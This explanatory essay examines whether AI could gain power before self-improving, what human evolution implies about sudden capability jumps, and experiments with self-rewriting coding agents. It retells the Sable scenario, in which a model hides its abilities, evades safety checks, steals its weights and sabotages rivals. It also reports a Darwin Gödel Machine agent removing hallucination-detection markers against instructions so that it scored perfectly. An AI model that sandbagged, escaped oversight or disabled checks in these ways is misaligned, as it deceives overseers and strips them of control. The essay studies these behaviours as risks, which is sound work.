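A system that could both seek power and do AI research might find it easier to gain power than to build a stronger version of itself. In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017), the LessWrong writer AlexMennen describes two thresholds. An intelligence explosion starts when an AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, and wants to do it. An AI gains a decisive advantage when it is sufficiently better than humanity at getting what it wants in the world. Which comes first depends on which task AI is better at, relative to humans, though most people assume it will be the explosion.

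AlexMennen gave two reasons why an AI might gain power before improving itself. The first was that AI could not yet program AI well in 2017, so this might turn out to be among the hardest tasks for it. That reason is weaker now, because programming has become one of the things AI does best. The second holds up better. An AI has reason to avoid building a stronger successor if it cannot make that successor share its goals, as Salib also argues. An AI with an explicit description of its goals could copy it into the next version, but a neural network has no such description. An AI that gains power without changing itself doesn't have to solve this problem.

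Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, tell a story with this order of events in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a fictional company called Galvanic tests a new model, Sable, by running it on 200,000 processors for 16 hours on difficult mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. During the run, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the company's safety checks no longer detect plans to escape. Sable solves a few of the easier problems and hides how much more it could do. It also repeats certain thoughts while it works, so that the next round of training will strengthen them in later copies.

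After Galvanic releases Sable to customers, the copies coordinate, steal the model's weights and set up a copy that nobody is watching. Sable then tries to improve itself but runs into its own alignment problem, because gradient descent would change its goals and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand while keeping them. Instead, it gathers money, influence and access to laboratories, and sabotages competing AI projects. Later, a virus designed by a version of Sable spreads around the world. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead and the survivors depend on AI for treatment. Sable doesn't understand its own workings well enough to improve itself without losing its goals until three years after its creation. It then rapidly becomes superintelligent.

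In the story, Sable gains control before it improves itself, but humanity goes extinct after the self-improvement. The obstacle to building a stronger system is also not absolute, since Sable designs the virus with a specialised version of itself that is more capable in biomedicine and limited to following orders. An AI might therefore get some of the benefits of a successor without trusting it with everything.

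Sable has advantages that today's leading models lack, such as a humanlike long-term memory and the ability to think as a single mind across all its processors. By the book's estimate, a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much as Sable does in that one run. The video channel AI in Context made a version closer to existing technology, which it describes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains its own weights. The channel concludes that more capable versions of current technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation without any breakthrough in design. A story cannot show how likely this is, and Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of theirs as a prediction.

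Sable's delay depends on nobody else improving it. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. They find it entirely plausible that this would have led easily to superintelligence, and say they chose an especially slow path to make events easier to follow. Developers can train a successor whether or not it shares the current model's goals, and companies such as Anthropic already give AI a growing share of that work.

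This reply gives a reason to think an early intelligence explosion is more likely, but it doesn't show that AI would become dangerous only after one. Some dangers could even come sooner as a result, because an AI that expected its developers to replace it with a model that had different goals would have a reason to act while it was still fairly weak. AlexMennen argues that because such an AI would be only slightly more capable than people, its attempt would be more likely to fail, and containment would be more useful against it than against a superintelligence.

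## What does evolution show?

People on several sides of this dispute appeal to human evolution because it is the only known case of general intelligence arising where there was none before. They draw two arguments from it. The existence argument is that natural selection produced human minds without intelligence or foresight, so a process need not be intelligent to create intelligence. The speed argument is that the change from chimpanzee-like ancestors to modern humans took little evolutionary time and little redesign of the brain, yet brought an enormous gain in power, so AI might make a similar jump.

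Either argument could fail while the other succeeds. If human intelligence evolved by small steps over hundreds of millions of years, the existence argument would be unaffected, but the speed argument would fail. If human intelligence instead depended on one very unlikely accident among African apes, the jump would be real, but nobody could infer that an unintelligent process can reliably create intelligence.

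### A process without foresight

Natural selection is an optimisation process, a procedure that searches for things that score well on some measure, and it works without planning ahead. Animals differ from one another, some of the differences affect how many surviving offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit many of those differences.

Evolution is also slow. Yudkowsky uses a standard result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes 875 generations, whereas an engineer who finds a 3 per cent improvement can use it the same day.

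If a process as crude as evolution produced human minds, skilled engineers should presumably be able to do it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people built aircraft. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished two versions of this reasoning. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers copy evolution's method by simulating it on fast enough computers. Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve, and the fact that it evolved on Earth is surprisingly weak evidence for that.

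### Nobody observes the failures

Human-level intelligence may eventually evolve on most planets with life, or it may require so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution produced it, because the planets where evolution failed have nobody on them to notice. The fact that humans evolved is therefore poor evidence of how likely evolution is to produce human-level intelligence.

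Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in one of those rooms, and after tails only 1 per cent of people are, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is itself evidence for possibilities with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two factors cancel and leave even odds.

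The existence argument depends heavily on the choice of rule. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers like us, so the self-indication assumption favours easy evolution so strongly that even contrary evidence at odds of a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter. This conclusion is suspiciously strong given that it uses almost no biology. By the same rule, anyone who gives some chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain of it. People who find this unacceptable can use the self-sampling assumption alone, but then the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about how hard it was, and they need evidence that observers were not certain to find.

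### Octopuses, crows and locks

Any civilisation must have intelligent ancestors, but humans also share their planet with other clever animals, which didn't have to be the case. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in intelligence. Evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system therefore doesn't seem to require extraordinary luck.

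Luck could still have played a part at other steps in evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons might have been extremely hard to evolve. Octopus and crow brains might also work in a way that evolution could not extend to human level, much as nobody can extend a chess program into a scientist. The fact that no other living species has reached human level is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, as humans did when they drove their closest relatives to extinction.

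The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose burglars each have one hour to pick a series of locks, each of which would normally take far longer. Nearly all of them fail, and you hear only from the few who succeed. You can infer something from their times about the number of locks, but little about how hard each one was, because successful burglars spend about as long on a lock that takes ten hours on average as on one that takes a million years. The chance of picking *n* such locks within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*, so among burglars who finish within the hour, the share who finish with at least a fifth of it left is 0.8ⁿ.

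Earth has probably been able to support life for about 4.4 billion years and may do so for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared with about a fifth of the time left. If their evolution required three exceptionally hard steps, about half of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so with at least that share of time left. With seven steps, 21 per cent would, and with 20 steps only about 1 per cent. The timing is therefore evidence against the idea that human evolution needed dozens of such steps. It is also evidence against intelligence evolving very easily, as the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983, because if intelligence usually took much less than four billion years, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.

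The result most relevant to AI concerns the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in that time. Yudkowsky considers a hard step improbable even in the 50 million years since our ancestors were roughly as intelligent as mice. But the model does allow one late hard step, which could be enough to mislead us.

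A hard step for evolution may be easy for an engineer. Complex cells and many-celled animals each seem to have taken about a billion years to evolve, but engineers have had no comparable trouble making complex things out of complex parts. Engineers can also imagine a whole wheel and then build it, whereas evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, despite their efficiency, because half a wheel is rarely useful to an animal.

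Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the existence argument has strong support under one rule and perhaps moderate support under the other. Since 2012, AI has provided evidence that doesn't depend on either rule. Gradient descent involves no understanding, yet it produces networks that write software and solve research problems in mathematics. However, these networks learned from text that intelligent people wrote.

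### The price of running evolution again

Repeating evolution on computers would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much by counting neurons. They assumed that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation would also have to run a billion times faster than life. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10³⁷ operations a second, kept up for a year. Using other assumptions about neurons, they got a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴.

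The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would have raised the figure to about 10³¹, the bottom of the range.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced a better-known estimate, the "evolution anchor". Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment over about 10¹⁶ seconds, and that their nervous systems averaged about 10⁴ operations a second, roughly as many as a tiny worm's. That comes to 10⁴¹ operations, which Cotra used as a rough upper limit on the compute needed to train an AI that could transform the economy.

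By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large, and it would still be two trillion times as large as a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's. Yet models now do a great deal of expert intellectual work, so developers evidently produced these abilities with a tiny fraction of the operations in the anchor.

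Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons to expect that engineers could produce intelligence with less computation than evolution would require. Much of what evolution produced is unnecessary for an engineer, who can use an electricity supply instead of the chemistry that powers a cell. Immune systems and parasites also evolve in response to each other over many generations, which does nothing for intelligence. Selection often works against intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. The same lethal mutations also keep appearing, because evolution has no record of which ones failed. Finally, an engineer can test a candidate on a short set of problems instead of simulating its whole life.

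They could not say whether these savings were a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Gradient descent saves more because it calculates how to adjust every weight at once, whereas natural selection gets one noisy result from an animal's entire life.

Language models need less computation than evolution did partly because they build on what evolution produced. They don't have to invent language, arithmetic or chemistry, because their training text already contains them. An AI that had to discover all this for itself might need far more computation, particularly if it had to learn in a realistic simulated world. Having simulated creatures control real robots would remove the need to simulate that world, but Shulman and Bostrom note that repeating the important stages of evolution at the speed of the physical world might take millions of years.

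### From chimpanzees to Moon landings

The speed argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species from their common ancestor. Yet chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, while humans have landed on the Moon. If such a small change can have such a large effect, a modest improvement to an AI might also transform what it can do.

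Yudkowsky argues from the brain's energy use that improvements to it did not run into sharply diminishing returns. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, the brain could have shrunk and saved food without losing ability. Brains grew instead, so the extra thinking must still have been worth the extra energy. He also argues that if each gain had been much harder than the last, other apes should have come close to catching up. He compares this to poison, which millions of species have evolved without any one of them having a monopoly.

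The anatomy fits the claim that little redesign was necessary. In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh more than 35 kilograms, because rodents with larger brains also have larger neurons. Primate brains pack neurons much more densely. The human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain, without any major new organ. Yudkowsky argues that evolution had no time to build one, because a mutation that helps only in combination with another cannot spread until the other is common, so complicated new machinery has to accumulate one layer at a time.

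Yudkowsky would therefore be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, and then needed another 90 to reach the level of modern humans, since most of the machinery would already be in place. However, AI has not developed along this path. Models became expert at mathematics and programming before they could control a robot with the skill of a chimpanzee, so nobody can identify a moment when AI passed the level of *Homo erectus* and measure the time from there. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this, as chess programs already beat people without resembling them.

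The comparison with chimpanzees also doesn't isolate the effect of a better brain. Yudkowsky acknowledges that there are far more humans than chimpanzees, and that humans can talk. A single person raised alone could not build a rocket. If most of humans' advantage came from the ability to build up knowledge across generations, further improvements to the brain may not produce another gain like it.

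Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely past this threshold. They pass on knowledge slowly and badly, whereas AI systems could copy complete skills from one to another. But he acknowledges that the step from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1 per cent of it might matter more than the step from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The speed argument depends heavily on which step matters more, and the fossil record does not show which.

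### Evolution was not selecting for technology

Christiano, who expects AI to improve without a sudden jump, offered a different explanation in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, arguing that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favoured those that were good at it. They evolved to find food, avoid danger and compete with other chimpanzees. If natural selection had favoured technological skill all along but produced almost none until the brain tripled in size, that would suggest AI might also improve suddenly. But if selection had not favoured the skill, a few simple changes might have been enough to produce it, and those changes would not have spread until they happened to become useful.

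Christiano thinks humans are clearly better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved to do, but that the difference is much less dramatic there. He also notes that natural selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to later generations, even though the species gains enormously. Selection cannot favour a trait for its benefits 10,000 years later.

AI developers, by contrast, work directly on the abilities they want. Thousands of people look for anything that makes a model better at programming, so they would probably soon notice a simple change that made it enormously better. They would find weaker versions first, and ability would rise in smaller steps. In the first of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversations, Ngo similarly observed that evolution optimised human brains very little for science, but he used this to argue that AI could become good at science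 before it became good at taking power.

Christiano's explanation is persuasive for abilities that developers measure, but less reassuring about important abilities that no test captures. Companies have many tests of whether a model can fix a software fault in an afternoon, but testing whether it would get steadily better at a job over two years is much harder. Developers could miss an easy improvement in that kind of learning for a while, much as easy improvements in technological skill went unexploited in apes.

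### Was it culture?

The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human jump came from a flaw in evolution that AI training does not share. Pope (2023) wrote *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* in response to Soares, who had predicted a "sharp left turn" in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, according to Mowshowitz (2023) in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*.

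The argument compares learning within a lifetime with evolution across generations. When an animal dies, nearly everything its brain has learned is lost. Its genes carry over, but they change very little in one generation. Suppose that a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years. The brain then makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for every step of evolution. Human culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

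On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the sudden change came when people found a way round the loss. Pope sees no similar loss for AI developers to repair. They put most of their compute into one large training run, rather than dividing it among millions of small models that are each trained briefly and then deleted. They do train each new model from scratch, but this wastes comparatively little of the earlier work. If every model uses ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Even reusing their training perfectly would be a tiny gain compared with a 100,000-fold one.

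If Pope is right, the speed of human evolution is no evidence that AI will jump in the same way. Pope says very fast progress could still happen if AI speeds up AI research, or if AI systems deliberately gather new data that teaches them useful skills, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than people do. He expects either to cause a smaller relative jump than culture did, and one that researchers could study in advance on weaker systems. The research-automation view is about AI speeding up AI research, so Pope's argument removes only the support that view might have drawn from human evolution.

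### What Pope leaves out

Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Shulman and Bostrom mention that wild crows hand down ways of making tools from sticks and leaves. Pope's argument allows for this, as long as animals pass on very little, but it complicates the history. Perhaps the amount passed on gradually increased until knowledge began to accumulate. Or perhaps humans developed something specific, such as a language that could express almost any idea, and knowledge began to accumulate as a result. In the second case, comparing how much information humans and AI systems pass on could miss the change that mattered, and AI researchers might one day discover something similar.

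Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about AI, makes a related objection in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He argues that knowledge grows through three processes: producing and passing on new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Pope concentrates on the passing on of ideas, where language models already resemble humans, but Byrnes thinks the other two processes matter at least as much. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense, discard the others and build on what remains.

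When Byrnes wrote, publicly available models could do little of this. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can change it permanently. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but its weights don't change, so the correction is lost unless somebody trains on it. If future systems could select and accumulate ideas for themselves, Byrnes expects their knowledge to go as far beyond present human knowledge as ours has gone beyond that of ancient Egypt.

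This is a gap in Pope's case, because millions of copies of a model may solve problems every day and keep almost nothing, like an animal species without culture. But Pope's arithmetic still implies that AI could repeat the human jump only on a smaller scale. Human brains made about a billion adjustments for every step of evolution. No company uses a billion times as much compute to run its models as to train them, so a method that saved everything the copies learned would preserve far less otherwise lost learning than human culture did.

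Byrnes and Pope also disagree about what limits the growth of knowledge. Pope treats new data from outside as the main source of new ability. Byrnes calls such data the "fuel" of discovery and good judgement the "engine and steering wheel", because choosing an experiment and interpreting its result both take judgement. He notes that some scientists learn much more than others from the same amount of measurement. Pope accepts that a system can teach itself when it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. Evidence from evolution is unlikely to show how often AI can do this without an outside check.

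### A fixed process with improving products

Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout human evolution, while the brains it produced improved. It was not completely fixed. Sexual reproduction let it combine useful mutations from different animals, and some researchers think the organisation of the genome changed in ways that made useful mutations easier to find. But no animal used its intelligence to redesign natural selection, and no early human redesigned their children's brains to make them more intelligent.

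Evolution produced human-level intelligence through ordinary optimisation, without recursive self-improvement. This is fairly direct evidence that AI could reach dangerous capability by weaker routes. A company that trains larger networks, or rewards a model for solving harder problems, also applies a fairly fixed procedure to a product that keeps improving. Nothing in human evolution suggests that the product must take over the procedure before it becomes powerful.

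Strong bootstrapping needs a further step, in which the product takes over the job and does it better. Yudkowsky's argument about reinvesting mental work relies on this step being absent from human history. He expects an AI that could improve its own mind to outpace people, who never could improve theirs. He may be right, but he is predicting the outcome of a process that never occurred in evolution. Human culture comes closer, but it improved people's tools and methods rather than their brains, so it resembles partial feedback in a laboratory more than a mind redesigning itself.

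AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go without human games, shows how much a program can improve through a fixed procedure. Its neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these outputs to explore 1,600 lines of play before each move, and usually chose a better move than the one the network rated most likely. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and gradient descent then adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved closer to the search program's choices and its estimates closer to the actual winner. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

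AlphaGo Zero began with random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero's training was a feedback loop, since each gain helped to produce the next. Its rating rose steeply at first and then much more slowly. But DeepMind's engineers chose its search method, learning rule and network design, and AlphaGo Zero never changed them. Its success is therefore good evidence that a simple procedure can create ability far beyond that of its designers, but weak evidence that a system could improve the procedure itself. Some research systems now try to do that by running an evolutionary search over an agent's own code.

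AlphaGo Zero and evolution never ran out of reliable feedback, because every game of Go has a clear winner and animals either survive in the physical world or don't. Byrnes notes that a program that checks formal proofs provides such feedback in mathematics, but nothing similar exists for law, military strategy or running a business. A fixed procedure could therefore make AI far better than people in some fields and leave it much weaker in others.

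### What would change people's minds

Evidence from biology could still strengthen or weaken the existence argument. Some biologists suspect, from studying comb jellies, that nervous systems evolved twice. If they did, it would be less likely that neurons evolved through extraordinary luck. Evidence from AI would count for more. If AI systems with very different designs all stalled for years because they lacked the same ability, despite much more compute, that might mean evolution had solved a much harder problem than it appears. Yudkowsky described a version of this in 2013, in which simple self-improving systems all stall at the same point somewhere below the level of a mouse. He warned, without much confidence, that the rest of the way might be easy for whichever system got past such a barrier.

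Genetics could help test the speed argument by showing how small the change from ape to human was. If many hundreds of brain-related genes had changed under intense selection, the human advantage would look more like the product of extensive selection than of a small change. This would weaken the claim that small changes to a mind bring large gains, although Yudkowsky could still argue that steady selection kept producing steady gains.

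Pope's case would weaken if a small change in design or scale made a model suddenly better in many unrelated fields, with no new training data to explain it. The case for a sudden jump would weaken if models kept passing human ability in one field after another, and each gain continued to follow from more compute or from data about that field.

The disagreement between Pope and Byrnes is the easiest to test directly. Researchers could let AI agents work together for months in a field without automatic checks, give them no new text or data from outside, and allow them to update their weights with whatever they judged to be right. If human experts found that the agents' knowledge kept growing and stayed sound, the result would favor Byrnes. If the agents' errors built up or their progress soon stopped, it would suggest that they still needed feedback from people or the physical world to identify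 good ideas.

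## Do programs that rewrite themselves keep improving?

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, some newer programs can rewrite part of the code they run on, and many improve a great deal. It is harder to show that an improved program is also better at finding the next improvement, which would make the process recursive.

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could rewrite and test. Ren, Chen and colleagues point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Language models can automate more of this work because they can suggest sensible changes to a program, whereas many earlier systems had to search through vast numbers of meaningless ones.

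The ancestor of today's systems is *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023). They began with a short program called an improver, which takes some code and a way of scoring it, prompts the language model GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Because the improver is itself code, they could run it on its own source. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a separate puzzle, which was to find a hidden rule in strings of ten binary digits when some of the examples were wrong. Average performance rose over the first three rounds. An improver from the fourth round also did better than the original on five other puzzles, raising the score on one of them from 21 to 75 per cent.

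The loop improved performance with GPT-4, but with the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell from round to round. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly, and a damaged improver is less able to repair itself. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider even the GPT-4 version full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

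The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this idea to a complete coding agent and keeps many versions of it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent, which consisted of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system keeps an archive of all the agents so far that can still edit code. At the start, the archive holds only the original agent.
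2. It picks a parent from the archive at random. An agent has a better chance if it scores well and has few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent goes through the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. Agents that can do so attempt more tasks, and on SWE-bench the most promising ones attempt 200 in all.
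5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

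A sensible programmer might have made the same changes. The original agent could only replace whole files, while a later one could view selected lines and replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a search that always built on the highest-scoring agent so far would have abandoned that line.

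### Does a better agent make better edits?

An editor that never changes can also produce better and better agents, so a rising score doesn't answer this question. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the original agent making all the edits. They also tried always choosing the highest-scoring agent as the parent, and keeping no archive. The Polyglot figures in the table come from the small set of tasks the system used during the search.

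| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed editor, the system still made 19 of the 30 points of progress on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Ordinary search therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement, and only the remaining 10 or 11 points could be due to better editors. There is some other evidence that the editors got better, since 51 per cent of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the editor was fixed. But Zhang and colleagues reported repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so it is unclear how much of the difference was luck.

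The agents also could not edit the part of the editing procedure that turns test logs into an instruction to change something. People had written that step for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that makes the edits, and it can rewrite both.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine had. The two systems differed outside coding, where skill at the task doesn't make an agent better at editing programs. On one task, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71 per cent, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at zero. A version of it that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents'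 score. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the early progress consisted of learning the format.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the editing skill itself. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and a robotics task, froze their editing parts, and had them build agents for grading mathematics solutions. The original editor made no progress in 50 rounds, with a median score of zero. The evolved hyperagents produced agents that scored 63 per cent. Transferring only the editing part gave 62 per cent, while transferring only the part that does the task gave 10 per cent.

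The experienced editors had added a record of past scores and a written memory of what had worked. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that its last change had made the paper reviewer accept far too many papers. These additions were useful for a task unrelated to the one they were developed on. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that a program improved its ability to improve.

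Experience gave the hyperagents a head start but did not clearly raise the level they eventually reached. In a longer comparison, they could keep changing their editing parts for 200 rounds. Those that started from scratch reached 61 per cent and the experienced ones 64, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

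Weco AI, which makes research agents, ran a similar experiment on agents that do machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed amount of money to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, a second agent looks at the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one. The research agent can see a public score while it works, but its grade depends on data it never sees.

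The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also equalled or beat the staff's agent on four outside tests that were not used for selection. One involved improving a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used for selection. On two of the four tests, though, an agent from round 47 did better than the final one from round 85.

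The staff's agent did all the rewriting in this run, using a more capable model than the research agents had, so the research agents did not improve themselves, despite the paper's title. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added what they call an ignition test. They gave the rewriting job to the agent from round 47 and compared it with the staff's agent, in three runs of 50 rounds each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The round-47 agent got close to its final level in about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the staff's agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

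### Choosing changes without a score

All of these systems use test scores to decide which versions to build on. This is slow and rewards luck. Suppose that 80 equally good agents each attempt 50 tasks, with a 40 per cent chance of solving any given task. The highest score will probably be about 57 per cent. The highest score therefore tends to exaggerate the improvement. The best agent from the Polyglot experiment, for instance, scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full test.

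In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues showed in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* that a coding agent can improve without these scores. In each round of their system, ELITE, a language model reads the current agent's code, proposes seven improvements, and builds each one as a separate version of that agent. Simple automatic checks then remove versions that don't run. The model compares the rest, works out which features duplicate or interfere with each other, and writes a compatible selection into one new agent. If the new agent passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the current one.

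The comparison between ELITE and the Darwin Gödel Machine used the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for both. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected its agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Neither system used the other two tests during the search.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
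| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost 27 points on the tasks it used for selection but nothing on the other two tests, so much of its apparent improvement was adaptation to one set of tasks. In 2025, however, an agent selected on SWE-bench doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot. That original agent was much weaker, so it may have had more general faults to fix.

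ELITE still depends on outside checks, even though it uses no task scores. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the average over the three tests fell to 52 per cent, below the starting agent's 62.7. The system's sense of what makes a good coding agent presumably also comes from outside, from the large amount of human-written software in the model's training data. This would explain how it can choose sensible features without trying them on real tasks. It may also mean that its good ideas are limited to what the model already knows.

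Chen and colleagues observe in their survey that the strength of self-improvement depends on how reliably the program's work is checked. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, and a model's unaided assessment of its own work is the least reliable.

### Gaming the test

Any AI system can learn to exploit a flawed test. A program that rewrites itself can also change the code the test relies on, and if this raises its score, later versions inherit the change.

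The Darwin Gödel Machine did this in a side experiment. Its underlying model sometimes made up results for tools it had not run, including reports that all the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix the problem. To detect invented results, they had the agent's code add a special marker to every real tool use. If the marker appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it.

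One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker could not detect the results the model was still inventing. High-scoring agents are more likely to be chosen as parents, so the agent that had disabled the checker was more likely to have offspring than the one that had partly solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the code was visible.

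The loop can favour a cheat even if nothing in the system is trying to cheat. In STOP, some improvers exceeded the limit on calls to the model, and the loop selected them because they did better than those that stayed within it. Another solution returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring formula gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. A person would notice that number at once, but an error that added five points could spread for many rounds before anyone found it.

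Self-improvement doesn't have to make cheating worse. Srikanth and colleagues measured cheating on tasks that involved writing faster code for the chips that train models, a type of task that AIDE² had not used for selection. They counted code as cheating if it was fast in a separate speed test but lost its advantage inside a real training program. The cheating rate fell from 55 per cent (21 of 38 cases) for the first agent to 32 per cent (12 of 38) for the last, compared with 39 per cent for the staff's agent. The sample is small, and nobody knows which rewrites caused the drop. Grading the agents on hidden data probably helped, because a trick that worked only on the public score would not have improved an agent's grade.

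The final agent in that run also made a useful repair to its scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The same ability to edit the script would also let an agent break it.

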